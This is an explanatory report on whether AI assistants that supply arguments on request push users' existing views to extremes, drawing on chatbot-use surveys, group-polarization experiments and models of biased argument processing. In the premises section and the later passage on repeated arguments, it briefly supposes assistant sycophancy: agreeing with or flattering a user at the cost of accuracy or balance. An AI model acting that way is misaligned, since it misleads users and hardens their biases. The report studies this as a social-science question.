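# Whether AI assistants that supply arguments on request make users' existing views more extreme

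## The prediction and what it claims

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for arguments, including reasons to accept a claim, reasons to doubt it, and replies to an opponent. Argument retrieval on request means that an assistant finds or composes such arguments because a user asked for them. Some research on how opinions form suggests that this could make people's views more extreme. Deffuant, Keijzer and Banisch (2023), in *Regular access to constantly renewed online content favors radicalization of opinions*, simulated people who choose what to watch from a very wide range of online content. The simulated opinions grew more extreme and initial prejudices grew stronger, even though the content held as many arguments for as against. Deffuant and colleagues had the early web in mind. Assistants offer an even wider choice and compose arguments on request, so the concern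 seems to apply to them too. Whether it does depends on further claims about users and assistants, not all of which can be safely assumed.

For example, a tenant who mildly favours rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge, might ask an assistant for the best arguments for it. She gets half a dozen, including that families can stay near their jobs and schools and that landlords cannot exploit the cost of moving. She has heard that rent control discourages building, so she asks how supporters answer this and economists' other objections, and the assistant tells her. After ten minutes she has read perhaps a dozen points in favour, and has seen the objections only alongside their rebuttals. The prediction is that she will end up more strongly in favour than she began, even if everything she read was true.

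She chooses what to ask, whereas a social media feed's ranking system decides what its readers see. Kotran (2026) draws the same contrast in the blog essay *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, writing that "A chatbot answers what you ask", but reaches the opposite conclusion. Kotran thinks chatbots may counteract the polarizing effects of social media, since people who turn to them get better sources and less fringe content. Both predictions could be true, because Kotran is comparing chatbots with feeds. A user could leave a bad feed for accurate answers and still move further in the direction she already leaned because of the questions she asks.

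A page of search results lists links to pages by people who may disagree with one another, and the reader has to pick among them. An assistant selects, orders and phrases the material itself, then returns a single answer. This difference is shrinking, though, because search engines now put AI summaries above the links. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes.

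This also differs from a persuasion campaign, in which a party or a company picks the view it wants people to hold. The tenant picked the view herself, and she already held it. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a similar case. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot's reply ruled out telling him how to vote and offered to investigate candidates "according to criteria you choose". Johnson then supplied the criteria, including that he was on the left on immigration. An assistant that promotes no view of its own can therefore still give answers shaped by the user's views.

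### How many people ask

Chatbot use is now ordinary in the United States. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of the 5,119 adults the Pew Research Center surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. Searching for information is the most common purpose, reported by 42% of all adults, or 86% of chatbot users. AP-NORC (2026), a research centre that the Associated Press runs with the survey organisation NORC, found much lower daily use, at 11%, up from 6% in 2024. The lower figure may be partly because its study was about where people get information.

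For politics, the estimates range from 8% to 40% of US adults, "depending on how you ask", according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), an audit by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) of how ChatGPT's answers vary with the user's history. The 40% comes from a 2026 report by the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic group, and the Carter Center, and the 8% comes from Pew.

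*Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in the week of 12 to 18 October. The 8% are those who said they were using chatbots at that time for information about that year's elections. The question was narrow, so people who had asked a chatbot about politics for other reasons had no reason to say yes. Half of adults use no chatbot at all. Among those who do, the share was 15%, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1.com that covers Pew's detailed results.

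CITP does not quote the question behind the 40%, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork. Other polls show how much the question matters. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports that 56% of adults never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics. That leaves up to 44% who do, but the question did not specify an election or a time limit. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, the polling firm Change Research reports that 15% of registered voters surveyed in May 2026 were likely to use chatbots to learn about candidates. Stanford Impact Labs, in *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, summarizes recent surveys as showing 10 to 15%.

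Pew's figures on news are a clearer example than any of these, because the same pollster asked both questions. In February 2026 Pew asked whether people ever use chatbots to get news, yes or no, and 13% of adults said yes. In August it offered four answers (often, sometimes, rarely and never), and 35% chose something other than never, as Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*. Growth cannot explain much of the difference, since the four-answer version had already produced 25% in 2025, before Pew asked the yes-or-no question. Apparently many people who would say no to that question will choose "rarely" when it is offered. If changing the answer options can nearly triple an estimate, a gap between 8% and 40% is less surprising.

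Survey results also depend on what respondents count as using AI. Someone who reads an AI summary above the search results may think they only googled something, as *voters are using ai to fact check*, an article in the newsletter Anchor Change, notes about voters. A question about chatbots will miss such people, and asking about "AI" instead will count only those who noticed that AI wrote the summary.

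None of these figures measures how many people, like the tenant, ask an assistant for arguments. Among Pew's election users, 76% wanted candidates' positions, 71% wanted to check something they had heard, and 40%, or about 3% of adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Pew did not ask about requests for arguments, and people may want arguments about rent control when no election is involved. The share of adults who ask for arguments is therefore unknown and could be well above 8%.

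### Four outcomes

Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society and behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select material that persuades users further in the direction they already leaned, so that they "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world". This contains two predictions, that users' positions may shift further and that users may become more sure of them. A study can easily confirm one without testing the other.

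Suppose people rate rent control from -4 (strongly against) to +4 (strongly for), with 0 as neutral. A person's rating is their attitude, and the rating's distance from 0, ignoring the sign, is the attitude's extremity.

| Outcome | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Extremization | Extremity after, minus extremity before | +1 becomes +3, or +1 becomes -3 |
| Amplification of the prior | Movement towards the side the person started on | +1 becomes +3 |
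| Higher belief confidence | A separate question, say from 0 to 100, on how sure the person is | Attitude stays at +2, sureness goes from 55 to 80 |
| Polarization | The gap between opposed camps in a population | Half at -1 and half at +1 become half at -3 and half at +3 |

Anyone whose prior is amplified becomes more extreme, but a person can also become more extreme without having their prior amplified. Someone who goes from +1 to -3 has become more extreme but abandoned their prior, and someone who starts at exactly 0 can become more extreme but has no prior to amplify.

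Group averages can hide changes in individual views. Suppose four people with attitudes of -1, -1, +1 and +1 read some arguments and end up at -3, -3, +3 and +3. Their average attitude stays at 0, while their average extremity rises from 1 to 3. A researcher who compared only the average attitudes would report that the arguments had no effect. Now suppose all four switch sides, so that the two who began at -1 finish at +3 and the two who began at +1 finish at -3. The average attitude, average extremity and gap between the camps are the same as in the first case, but nobody's prior view has been amplified. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by tracking each person's attitude.

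Extremization can also happen without opposed camps. If four people at +1, +1, +2 and +2 move to +3, +3, +4 and +4, each has moved further in the direction they already leaned, but they are no further apart than before. Psychologists often use "polarization" for a change in one person, but keeping the word for populations avoids confusing a town where everybody has moved to +4 with one that has split into two opposed camps.

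The scale can distort measured changes in extremity. A person at 0 can only move outwards, so any random change between two measurements looks like extremization, while a person at +4, the top of the scale, can only stay there or move back. A before-and-after difference therefore means little without a comparison group that answers the same questions twice and reads no arguments in between.

### The argument in five premises

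The prediction about the tenant rests on an argument with five premises.

1. **Accepted arguments add up to an attitude.** Where she stands on rent control depends on which arguments she has taken on board, for and against. If her view really comes from her party or her lease, and the reasons are decoration, then fresh reasons will not move it much.
2. **People accept agreeable arguments more readily.** This is biased processing, and modellers give its strength a symbol, β. At β = 0 she judges an argument without regard to whether it suits her. As β rises she waves through the arguments that fit her present attitude and finds fault with the rest.
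3. **The stock on offer is far larger than before.** The argument pool is everything on the issue that she could come to consider, and her choice set is what she can pick from at a given time. A newspaper reader's choice set is whatever the editors printed that week. With an assistant, the choice set is close to the whole pool.
4. **Users ask mainly from their own side.** Call this steering, with strength γ. It overlaps with selective exposure, the preference for information that agrees with what one already thinks, but it does not require any such preference. Someone who types "why does rent control work" has tilted the answer, perhaps without meaning to.
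5. **The assistant gives what the user asks for, in a form that favours the asker.** Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or balance, would make this worse. It is not essential, since a faithful answer to a one-sided request is one-sided.

The conclusion is that users' existing views become more extreme, which was called amplification of the prior above. It doesn't imply anything about how confident users are in those views. Polarization would follow only if people on both sides of a question used assistants this way.

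An example with invented numbers shows how the premises work together. Suppose the tenant's attitude is the number of arguments she accepts for rent control minus the number she accepts against it. She starts with three for and two against, which puts her at +1. The assistant then gives her four new arguments on each side. If she is even-handed and accepts two from each side, she has five for and four against and stays at +1. If she is biased and accepts three for and two against, she has six for and four against and moves to +2, even though the answer was balanced. If she instead asks only for arguments in favour, gets four and accepts three, she has six for and two against and moves to +4.

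The argument depends on the premise that attitudes are built out of arguments, but its other premises need not all hold fully. Biased processing can make her view more extreme without any steering, as when the balanced answer took her to +2, and a large stock of arguments lets this continue for as long as she keeps reading. Steering can also make her view more extreme without biased processing, if the assistant goes along with it. An assistant that added the other side's case unasked would make steering much weaker, but it would not change how she judges what she reads.

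The same arithmetic can also move her back towards the middle. The worked example assumed that all eight arguments were new to her, which is unlikely for someone who already leans one way. Suppose she already knew two of the four arguments in favour, so hearing them again adds nothing. She accepts the other two. All four arguments against are new to her, and she accepts three. She now has five arguments on each side, which puts her at 0. She is still biased, since she rejected one opposing argument and none in favour, but she heard fewer new arguments for her side than against it.

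## Persuasive-argument theory and the group experiments behind it

The claim that accepted arguments add up to an attitude comes from research on small groups. In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists wanted to know why people who discuss a question with others who lean the same way tend to come out leaning further. Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed persuasive-argument theory, which attributes this shift to the arguments people pick up from one another. These experiments involved no AI assistants, so whether their findings apply to the tenant and her assistant depends largely on which parts of the effect need a group and which need only arguments.

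### Groups that lean one way lean further

The research began with Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option with a fairly good outcome and a risky one with a very good outcome. They gave riskier advice after discussing the case. Psychologists called this the risky shift, although discussion makes some groups more cautious. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, credit Myers and Arenson with showing in 1972 that groups move further in the direction they already leaned. More than 200 studies have since found the same effect in groups whose members all start on the same side.

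Moscovici and Zavalloni extended the finding to political attitudes in 1969. After discussion, French students' mild approval of de Gaulle and mild dislike of Americans both grew stronger. On a scale from -3 to +3, the averages moved from 0.90 to 1.18 for de Gaulle and from -0.61 to -1.09 for Americans, according to Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude's 1973 review of the early experiments, *Group-Induced Extremization*. Myers and Bishop (1970) sorted people into groups by racial prejudice and had each group discuss race relations. On a scale from -9 to +9, the prejudiced groups moved from -1.10 to -3.01 and the others from 2.94 to 3.41, so the gap between them grew from about 4 points to about 6.4.

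Those are group averages, and an average can become more extreme when no individual does. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and -2, whose average is +1.5. If the dissenter moves to 0 and the others stay put, the average rises to +2, but average individual extremity falls from 2.5 to 2 because the only person who changed became more moderate. Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the published effect came from dissenters moving toward the majority in this way. In support, they could cite Kogan and Wallach (1966), who had found no rise in individual extremity, though Myers and Bishop did find one in 1971 on questions where most people leaned the same way.

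This report concerns individual users, so the relevant measure is how extreme each person's views are. Brauer and colleagues measured this in 35 groups of four students, choosing for each group five issues on which all four members took the same side. Extremity could range from 0 to 14. After adjustment for people's starting views, it averaged 5.81 on the issues they discussed and 4.84 on those they did not. Individuals in like-minded groups therefore become more extreme, by about one point in this study.

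### What the theory holds

According to Burnstein and Vinokur, every issue has a pool of arguments, and each person knows only some of them. A person's attitude reflects the balance of the arguments she knows, weighted by how persuasive she finds them. Discussion moves her towards one side when it gives her a persuasive argument for that side that she didn't already know. If she already knows every argument she hears, her attitude should not change, however many people agree with her.

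Suppose the pool of arguments on rent control contains six for it (P1 to P6) and three against (C1 to C3), all equally persuasive. Three neighbours each know some of these arguments and tell the others all the ones they know. As before, a person's attitude is the number of arguments they know for rent control minus the number they know against it.

| Person | Known before | Attitude before | New arguments heard | Attitude after |
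|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | P1, P2, P3, C1 | +2 | P4, P5, P6, C2 | +4 |
| Bob | P1, P4, C1 | +1 | P2, P3, P5, P6, C2 | +4 |
| Carl | P1, P5, P6, C1, C2 | +1 | P2, P3, P4 | +4 |

All three people end up more extreme, although none of them was biased or held anything back. They finish at +4, one point beyond the +3 balance of the whole pool, because none of them had heard of C3. In real discussions people mostly voice the arguments for their own side, which would add to the shift. If all three had started out knowing only P1, P2 and C1, they would have agreed with each other, learned nothing new and stayed at +1.

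The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this mechanism well known outside psychology. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he names two main causes of the shift: social influence and limited argument pools. A group of like-minded people starts with a small, already skewed set of arguments, and when members share them, everyone ends up with a similarly skewed set.

Ann's case also shows that the effect of new arguments depends on how people combine them. If she adds them up, she goes from +2 to +4. If she instead scores each argument +1 or -1 and takes the average, she starts at (3 - 1)/4 = 0.5 and finishes at (6 - 2)/8 = 0.5, so four new arguments, three of them on her side, do not change her view. Hinsz and Davis (1984), in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, varied both the number of arguments and their persuasiveness, and found that each had a significant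 influence. They judged a weighted-average version of the theory incomplete because it does not account for the number of arguments. This counts in favour of the worry about assistants, because if people only averaged, a longer list with the same mix of arguments would not change their views.

### Arguments or company

The rival explanation is social comparison. People want others to see them favourably, and on many questions that means being a little further than average in the approved direction. Roger Brown described virtue as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". Someone who thought herself unusually keen on rent control learns in discussion that her neighbours are just as keen, so she takes a stronger position to stand out again. When everyone does this, the group's average becomes more extreme. Supporters of this account could show that people's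 attitudes became more extreme when they saw others' answers without any discussion.

Burnstein and Vinokur tried to separate the effect of hearing arguments from the effect of learning other people's positions. In experiments published in 1973 and 1974, they let participants hear new arguments without learning where the other members stood, and attitudes still shifted. In 1975 they addressed a finding that was awkward for their theory, that seeing other people's answers can be enough to shift attitudes. They argued that someone who learns that others have chosen differently wonders why and thinks up arguments for herself. Consistent with this, participants who learned the others' choices shifted if they could think about the issue, but not if the experimenters kept them thinking about something else.

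Sanders and Baron were unconvinced, and argued in 1977 that both processes are at work, "with persuasive arguments facilitating the shifts motivated by social comparison". On this view, people want to move for social reasons, and arguments give them grounds for doing so. Burnstein and Vinokur replied the same year, in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for the effect. But by 1995, according to Brauer and colleagues, both explanations had plenty of support and researchers generally accepted both. Another explanation, from Friedkin's *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (1999), is that shifts come from unequal influence among the members, which requires neither a special stock of arguments nor a wish to stand out.

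Both theories predict that a like-minded group will become more extreme, so such a group cannot show which theory is right. A group split into two opposed camps is a better test. Suppose Ann, at +2, meets Dan, who is at -2 because he knows P1 and all three arguments against. After they share their arguments, each knows three for and three against, so both should end up at 0. If people instead compare themselves with their allies and want to outdo them, the camps should move apart.

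In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978), Vinokur and Burnstein report two experiments with 455 undergraduates in groups split into opposing camps. The camps moved much closer together. The groups as a whole also became more extreme, as groups usually do, but this shift was much smaller. The camps converged less on more popular topics, which fits persuasive-argument theory if people have already heard most of the arguments on those topics.

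This is some of the best evidence for the theory, though people in a divided group might also converge because they dislike disagreement. Measuring how much the arguments themselves contribute requires a comparison group whose members learn each other's opinions but hear no arguments.

### How a population splits without repulsion

Mäs and Flache (2013) ran that comparison in *Differentiation without Distancing*, though to answer a different question. In most mathematical models of social influence, people move towards the average opinion of those they talk to, and the whole population eventually agrees. To produce two opposed camps, modellers usually had to assume that people move away from the opinions of those they dislike, but the experimental evidence for this is mixed. Mäs and Flache showed that a population can split without this assumption if people exchange arguments and prefer to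 talk to those who think like them (homophily).

Each simulated person in their model holds a fixed number of arguments, scored +1 or -1, and her opinion is their average. At each step the computer picks one person and then a partner for her. The chance of picking a given partner is proportional to the similarity of their opinions (1 if identical, 0 if at opposite ends) raised to a power *h*, the strength of homophily. If one candidate has similarity 1 and another 0.5, the first is twice as likely to be picked at *h* = 1, 16 times at *h* = 4 and 256 times at *h* = 8. The person picked first then adopts one of her partner's arguments, chosen at random, and forgets her own oldest one.

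In one run, Mäs and Flache gave 100 simulated people 10 arguments each, five for and five against, from a pool of 30 for and 30 against. Everyone therefore started with an opinion of 0, and under the averaging models no opinion could have changed. But here someone soon learned an argument for and forgot one against, which left six for and four against, an opinion of +0.2. That person was then more likely to talk to others with positive opinions, who were more likely to supply further arguments in favor. After about 30,000 steps, almost the whole population had split into two camps of similar size at -1 and +1, even though the pool was balanced and nobody rejected opposing arguments or tried to be different from anyone.

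This requires strong homophily. With 20 people and 500 runs at each setting, every run ended in agreement when *h* was below 3, and one run ended in a split at *h* = 3. Splits became more common as *h* rose further. When homophily is moderate, people occasionally talk to somebody from the other side, pick up a counterargument and pass it on to their allies, which usually brings the camps back together.

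The experiment that accompanied the model had 96 participants, in groups of eight. They chose where to put a new leisure centre between two imaginary towns, on a scale from -50 (in town A) to +50 (in town B). Half of each group received two arguments for A and one for B, and the other half received the reverse. Each person talked by computer with the three people whose arguments leaned the same way as theirs, then with the four whose arguments leaned the other way. A third of the groups exchanged only opinions, a third only arguments, and a third both.

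| What people exchanged | Change in polarization per round with similar partners | Change per round with opposed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | -0.21 (not significant) | -1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | -2.75 |
| Both | +1.91 | -2.74 |

Camps grew further apart only when like-minded people exchanged arguments. Learning only that a partner agreed with them had no such effect, which is hard to reconcile with social comparison. In the second phase, opposed partners came closer together in all three conditions, with no sign of repulsion, and did so more than twice as fast when they exchanged arguments. So some of the convergence that Vinokur and Burnstein saw may well have come from compromise, though arguments probably caused most of it.

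The design considerably favored the theory. Everyone who had two arguments for A had the same single argument for B, so a like-minded partner could never supply a new opposing one. The first phase therefore shows how people respond to new arguments that all favor one side, but gives little evidence of how often they meet such arguments in ordinary conversation. Participants also had no prior view about the two towns, so they had only the arguments to judge by, whereas the tenant can also consider her lease and perhaps her political party.

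Mäs and Flache also had to drop 6 of their 18 sessions because more than one participant in each initially leaned towards the town with fewer arguments. They evidently thought one argument outweighed the other two, even though the experimenters had picked only arguments that people in pilot studies rated as important. Counting arguments, as in the examples about Ann and the tenant, is therefore a rough approximation even on a question invented for the experiment.

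### From a discussion group to an assistant

Novelty is the part of the theory that applies most easily to an assistant. The theory requires a source of persuasive arguments the person doesn't already have, and an assistant can supply more of these than three neighbours can. The 1973 and 1974 experiments also suggest that arguments persuade people who don't know the speaker's view. This matters because an assistant may have no view of its own for the user to compare with hers.

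But the assistant can also supply C3. In Sunstein's explanation, like-minded groups go to extremes because their pool of arguments is limited and skewed, and an assistant removes the limit. If Ann asked it for every argument on both sides and gave each its proper weight, she would finish at +3 instead of +4, or at 0 if the pool were balanced. Mäs and Flache similarly argue that if their participants forgot nothing and kept exchanging arguments, they would eventually know all of them and should then hold moderate opinions. On persuasive-argument theory alone, a large, balanced stock of arguments should moderate a patient reader with a good memory. She would become more extreme only if something kept her sample lopsided, such as forgetting, biased processing or the questions she asks.

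In a discussion group, the members' own leanings tilt the arguments toward one side. When Myers and Bishop counted the arguments in their 1971 discussions, 76% favoured the side that most participants already preferred. The tenant consulting an assistant has no such majority around her, so her own questions would have to create the tilt. If she asks only for the case in favour, she is in much the same position as someone in the first phase of the leisure-centre experiment, whose partners had no new arguments for the other side.

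The political scientist James Fishkin's deliberative opinion polls resemble an assistant that offers both sides of an issue without being asked. In these polls, people with varied views discuss public issues using prepared materials that set out competing claims. Sunstein notes that the groups do not systematically move to extremes, and attributes this to the materials. He may be right, but the groups also mix people with different views, and the 1978 experiments suggest that this alone would bring their views closer together. The polls also differ in that a third party chose the materials, whereas someone using an assistant decides what to ask for next.

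Steering is roughly equivalent to homophily in Mäs and Flache's model, except that the user chooses a question rather than a partner. They made a similar connection in 2013, suggesting that personalized search engines could expose people to more like-minded arguments without their noticing. If the comparison holds, mild steering might do little harm, since an occasional strong objection would be enough to keep a user moderate. But the model's threshold doesn't apply to assistants, because it depends on allies passing a counterargument around and reminding one another of it, and someone alone with an assistant may read a good objection once and forget it.

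Social comparison plays little part when the tenant asks an assistant, because she has no neighbours to outdo or majority to please. Whatever those motives added to the shifts in discussion groups will be missing. They could return in a weaker form if the assistant tells her what most tenants or most economists think. By Burnstein and Vinokur's 1975 reasoning, learning what others think could also lead her to come up with arguments of her own.

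Talking in a discussion may also change the speaker's own views, which was the main subject of the experiments by Brauer and colleagues. Members of 35 four-person groups talked in pairs, with 30 seconds each to speak. The schedule varied how often people stated their view on an issue separately from how often they heard about it. Each extra statement of one's own view added 0.09 points of extremity, so six statements instead of none added about half a point out of 14. Hearing others more often had no reliable effect. Hearing from more people seemed to add 0.21 points for each additional person, although that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

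Recordings from 16 of the groups unexpectedly suggested that restating a view went with greater extremity mainly in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. The researchers tested this in a second study, with 44 groups of three in freer discussion. They told one member of each group either to reuse the others' arguments as much as possible or to avoid doing so. Each time people stated their own view, it became 0.44 points more extreme in the groups where that member reused arguments. In the other groups the effect was 0.14 points, which was not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the conditions was only marginally significant until the researchers removed one group that had almost nothing to say about any issue. Brauer and colleagues thought the most likely reason for the effect was that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument. This goes slightly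 beyond persuasive-argument theory, since an argument the person had just voiced seems to have gained weight.

An assistant could easily do the same. If the tenant writes that rent control keeps families near their schools, the assistant may repeat her point in better words and approve of it. That may or may not validate her the way a fellow student's agreement would. An assistant is also a single source, and the number of different people seemed to matter in the first study. The effect also depends on her stating a view, which a user who types only "arguments for rent control" has not done.

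## When balanced arguments moderate a view and when they harden it

The second premise of the argument about assistants is that people more readily accept arguments that support their existing views. Experiments since 1979 have largely found this bias, but their results are much less consistent on whether reading a balanced set of arguments then makes people's views more extreme.

### Biased ratings and reported change

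For *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited supporters and opponents of capital punishment and showed them two purported studies of whether the death penalty deters crime. One seemed to confirm the reader's view and the other seemed to contradict it. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing and reported moving further toward the view they already held, so the same mixed evidence apparently drove them further apart.

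Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker. A supporter of rent control might therefore read the case against it more closely than the case for it, and come away with new rebuttals. This extra scrutiny can be rational, since a claim that conflicts with much of what a person knows may deserve a harder look. But it still makes her more likely to accept arguments for her existing view than arguments against it.

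Taber and Lodge suspected that later researchers had failed to repeat the 1979 result because their materials were too dull to provoke participants. In *Motivated skepticism in the evaluation of political beliefs* (2006), they gave students with strong views on gun control and affirmative action impassioned arguments from real interest groups on both sides. Many of the students reported stronger attitudes afterwards, according to Velez and Liu's *Confronting Core Issues* (2024), which tested the same idea with arguments written by AI.

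Other researchers found biased ratings without extremization. Banisch and Shamon (2022), in *Biased processing and opinion polarization*, list four studies that found extremization after people read conflicting arguments and four that did not, including studies of Arctic oil drilling and climate change. They think the studies' methods differ too much for this count to be conclusive.

An especially important difference in method is that Lord and colleagues relied on people's own descriptions of how their views had changed. To describe a change, a person has to recall her earlier view and compare it with her current one. Suppose the tenant is at +2 and reads one study she likes and one she thinks is shoddy. Asked whether the reading has made her more favourable to rent control, she may well say yes, because she has just found another reason to think she is right. Yet she might have rated herself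 at +2 both before and after. Her "yes" could also mean that she feels surer, which is a change in belief confidence rather than in attitude.

In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that biased judgements of essays went along with reported attitude change. But Velez and Liu count this work, along with Kuhn and Lao (1996), among the failures to replicate extremization when researchers measured the attitudes themselves rather than reported change. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* distinguishes people who move from a moderate view to an extreme one from people who start out neutral and adopt a moderate view. Both shifts count as extremization, but only the first can amplify a prior view. Kuhn and Lao regard only that shift as genuine polarization, and found it to be real but infrequent.

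More recent work has found similar results. Guess and Coppock (2020) found no extremization in three large survey experiments on charged topics such as gun control, the minimum wage and capital punishment, and called it "the exception, not the rule". According to Velez and Liu, Coppock reported in 2023 that people across many experiments moved towards the evidence by about the same amount whatever their initial views. This is a problem for the second premise, since people who discount opposing evidence should move less when they see it. Perhaps people can rate an opposing argument as weak and still be partly persuaded by it. If so, ratings are a poor guide to which arguments people accept, and researchers have to measure how attitudes change.

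### Fourteen arguments about power stations

Shamon and colleagues ran an online experiment with balanced arguments in Germany in 2017. They published it in 2019, and Banisch and Shamon describe it in detail. The 1,078 participants rated their attitudes to six ways of generating electricity: coal, gas, onshore wind, offshore wind, open-space solar and biomass. Each then read seven arguments for and seven against one of these, chosen at random, and rated all six again. Between 170 and 197 people read about each technology.

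Experts in engineering, physics, economics and social science wrote the arguments. Each argument appeared on its own page, and the researchers randomized whether the favourable or the unfavourable block came first. Participants rated how persuasive each argument was, from 0 to 8, and said whether they already knew it. They were unpaid volunteers from an opt-in panel, so they don't represent the German population.

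A simple measure of bias is a person's average rating of the seven favourable arguments minus their average rating of the seven opposing ones. Most people who began in favour of a technology rated the favourable arguments higher, and most who began against it rated the opposing arguments higher. The gap was small for neutral people and largest for those at the ends of the attitude scale. Hardening is this increase in biased processing as attitudes become more extreme.

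Even so, the experiment did not make participants more extreme overall. Some became more extreme and others more moderate. Banisch and Shamon wanted to know how strong the bias would have to be for extremization to outweigh moderation.

### The expected change after reading both sides

Banisch and Shamon's model counts accepted arguments, as in the earlier examples. Each side of an issue has M arguments, and a person who accepts *f* arguments for and *a* against has the attitude o = f - a. They set M at 4 so that o runs from -4 to +4, matching the survey's nine-point scale, although the participants had read seven arguments per side.

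Next comes the chance that she accepts an argument she does not already hold. For an argument in favour, the chance is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-βo))

and for an argument against, it is 1 - p. If β is 0, both chances are one half. If β is positive and she leans in favour, p is above one half. The formula multiplies β by o, so the same β produces a stronger tilt in people with more extreme attitudes. Hardening is therefore part of the model.

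Now she reads all 2M arguments. Those she already holds change nothing. That leaves M - f new arguments in favour and M - a against, so on average her attitude changes by

(M - f)p - (M - a)(1 - p).

If the tenant at +2 already accepts three of the four arguments for rent control and one of the four against, she has one argument left to gain on her own side and three on the other. With no bias, she accepts each remaining argument with probability 0.5, which adds 0.5 and subtracts 1.5, so she moves by -1 on average. At β = 0.4, she accepts a favourable argument with probability 0.69 and an opposing one with probability 0.31. The sum is 0.69 - 0.93 = -0.24, so she still becomes more moderate on average. At β = 0.8, the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17 and the sum is about +0.33, so she becomes more extreme on average even though the set of arguments is balanced.

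The same attitude can rest on different arguments, however. She would also be at +2 if she accepted two arguments for and none against, or all four for and two against. A survey cannot tell these cases apart, so Banisch and Shamon treat all the possible combinations as equally likely. On average, a person then holds M arguments in total, which means that f = (M + o)/2 and a = (M - o)/2. Putting these into the expression above reduces it to Mp - f, which is M(p - 1/2) - o/2. Since 2p - 1 equals tanh(βo/2), the result is

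expected change = (M/2) tanh(βo/2) - o/2.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 and levels off at -1 and +1. Banisch and Shamon print the formula as

expected change = 2 tanh(βo/2) - 2o/M.

The two versions are identical at M = 4, the only value they use.

The first term is the outward push from biased processing. It grows with β but levels off, because at most she can accept every argument on one side and reject every argument on the other. The second term is the pull towards the middle from arguments that are new to her. The further she leans, the more of her own side's arguments she already holds and the fewer of the other side's.

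When her attitude o is near neutral, tanh(βo/2) is almost equal to βo/2, so with M = 4 the expected change is roughly (β - 0.5)o. On average, her attitude therefore moves towards neutral when β is below 0.5 and away from it when β is above 0.5. In general the threshold is 2/M, so it falls as the number of arguments grows.

This table gives the expected change for people who start at different points on the favourable side. The figures for opponents are the same with the signs reversed.

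| β | Starts at +1 | Starts at +2 | Starts at +3 | Starts at +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.50 | -1.00 | -1.50 | -2.00 |
| 0.3 | -0.20 | -0.42 | -0.66 | -0.93 |
| 0.4 | -0.11 | -0.24 | -0.43 | -0.67 |
| 0.5 | -0.01 | -0.08 | -0.23 | -0.48 |
| 0.6 | +0.08 | +0.07 | -0.07 | -0.33 |
| 0.8 | +0.26 | +0.33 | +0.17 | -0.16 |

So the switch at 0.5 applies only to people with mild views. At β = 0.6, people at +1 and +2 become more extreme by less than a tenth of a point, while people at +3 and +4 still become more moderate. Someone who already accepts every argument for her side won't become more extreme by hearing them again, and any opposing argument she accepts can only moderate her view.

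The averages also combine people who start with the same attitude and the same bias but move in opposite directions. At β = 0.4, a person at +2 who knows two arguments for and none against has an expected change of +0.14, toward a more extreme view. Another person at +2 who knows all four arguments for and two against has an expected change of -0.62, toward a more moderate one. On this model, people who know little about either side are the most likely to become more extreme after a balanced answer, which could matter when people consult an assistant about something new to them.

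### How close the estimates are to the threshold

Banisch and Shamon estimated β by trying values from 0 to 1.2 and choosing the one whose predictions came closest to the attitude changes in the experiment. Across all 1,078 people, the best value was about 0.5, right at the threshold. It was about 0.3 for gas and for biomass, and about 0.6 for coal, onshore wind, offshore wind and solar. In every case, the model fitted the data better with some bias than with none.

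Banisch and Shamon give no standard errors or confidence intervals for these values in their text. Gas and biomass are about 0.2 below the threshold, and the other four are only about 0.1 above it, each estimated from fewer than 200 people. For those four, the model also fit fairly well at much higher values of β, which suggests that the data do not set a clear upper limit. It seems safer to conclude that people processed arguments about gas and biomass with less bias than to conclude that arguments about coal, wind and solar made them more extreme.

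The model also has no way to represent people who ignore the arguments. If someone ignores all 14 and gives the same rating twice, the formula can produce a change of zero only if the push and the pull cancel out, which happens at β = 0.51 for a person at +1, 0.55 at +2 and 0.65 at +3. A group that the arguments did not affect at all would therefore get an estimate a little above the threshold, much like the estimates for coal, wind and solar. Banisch and Shamon treat unchanged attitudes at the ends of the scale as a sign of strong bias, but some of those people may just not have cared what the arguments said.

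Banisch and Shamon suggest that the technologies differ because the public has argued about coal, wind and solar for much longer, so views on them are more settled. They call this speculation. It fits their interpretation that people with more settled views are more biased, but it fits equally well if those people just don't change their views.

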